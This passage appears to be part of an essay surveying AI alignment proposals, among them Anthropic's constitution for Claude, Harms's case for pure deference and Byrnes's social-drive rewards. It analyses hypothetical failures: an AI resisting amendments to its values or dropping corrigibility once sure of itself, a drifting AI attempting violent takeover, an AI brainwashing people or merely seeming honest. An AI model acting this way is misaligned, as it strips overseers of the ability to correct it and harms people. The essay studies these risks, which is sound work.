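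Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with complicated, evolving preferences will want them to evolve in its own way. It won't want to replace its heuristics with the ones humans find compelling, just as you wouldn't want to be moved by arguments about which cubes are the most cubic. So for human-like philosophy to guide an AI's reflection, training would have to instil it before the AI had a settled way of revising its preferences.

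### Giving a model reasons

Anthropic is already trying something like this. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models that sets out the character and values it wants them to have. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles to explaining why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways, hoping Claude would apply the reasons sensibly in new situations. Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic called the document a crucial part of training but acknowledged that Claude might not always live up to it. The constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude, which learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

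In the constitution, Anthropic also says it hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values. Anthropic adds that it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shapes Claude's opinion of it.

According to a set of notes also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic has since had four Claude models read the full text and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed the text, what it would change and which provision was weakest. Claude Mythos Preview began its answer with "yes" all 25 times. Because the model was trained to agree with the text, this is weak evidence of what it would do after much longer reflection, or if it could edit itself. Its answers about the weakest provision might be more useful, since they suggest which parts of the text it would question first if it reflected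 further.

Explaining the reason for a rule carries its own risk, because a model can conclude that the reason no longer applies. If a model accepts correction because people can't yet tell whether its values are good, it loses that reason once it becomes sure that they are. Carlsmith warns of this problem in proposals that make an AI corrigible by keeping it uncertain, because the uncertainty may end. The constitution tries to avoid the problem by asking Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, whatever its other reasoning suggests. For that to work, Claude would have to leave this priority alone while reflecting on everything else.

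Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, rejects this approach. In an interview with Wiblin, he argues that developers should give an AI no values about the world, only a disposition to defer to its operators. He thinks that even preferences people share would become distorted as the AI repeatedly improved itself, and would eventually lead to a violent takeover attempt. But the AI's deference would also have to survive repeated self-improvement. Harms could reply that a deferential AI would let people repair the damage. That is true, though, only while the AI remains deferential enough.

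In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic will amend the constitution. If Claude came to endorse the present version as its final goals, it would judge any amendment by that version, as the AI with utility function U judged a change to V. It would have a motive to resist the amendment unless its commitment to accepting correction was stronger than its attachment to the text.

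### Starting from human social drives

Byrnes works on an earlier stage, the drives an AI would reflect with. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AI that learns as he thinks the human brain does, by reinforcement from built-in rewards, and asks which rewards its programmers should write. He proposes adapting two human ones. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you, which he believes grows into pride, a self-image and respect for social norms. He would probably leave out their hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

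Sympathy and approval rewards could each be dangerous without the other. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips because that would make them feel good. An AI that only wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes wants the AI to take pride in being honest and helpful, rather than merely want to seem so.

Byrnes describes two ways a person could come to take pride in something. Someone might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and that love becomes part of how he sees himself. Byrnes distrusts the first way for AIs, because learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest. He prefers to start from a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

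Byrnes considers several ways this could fail. The AI might care about too few things and treat people the way people treat bacteria, or care about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human honesty might depend on a slight chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence wouldn't face. Sympathy might also come to dominate by gradually shifting social norms until everyone accepted a world of pure bliss. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight could notice that it was shifting the norms and object. But he admits that the two rewards have to be in balance and that nobody knows the right settings.

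Yudkowsky and Soares accept that reflection can favour kindness in a mind that already has kindness among its drives. This gives Byrnes's plan some support, but they would doubt that programmers could build the drive accurately enough. An AI might also have the drive without the attitudes that make people want to keep it, like the AI in their example that discards its curiosity. Byrnes has a similar worry about his own plan, which he compares to a Rube Goldberg machine, and he wonders whether it would hold up under new technologies, new ideas and self-modification. He says in a footnote that if the plan worked at all, the AI would probably keep its motives when it redesigned itself, but that he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

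Byrnes is less confident about what he calls the value drift dilemma. If developers don't lock in values such as opposition to torture, nobody can predict what the AI will want once its understanding has changed radically. Locking them in rules out moral growth and leaves the AI with values that may break when the world changes. He thinks keeping the AI away from new technology wouldn't avoid the problem, because rigorous armchair philosophy can change an AI's concepts just as severely. He leans towards leaving values open, as humanity always has, and trusting the AI to use its foresight to protect the ones that matter to it. He expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.
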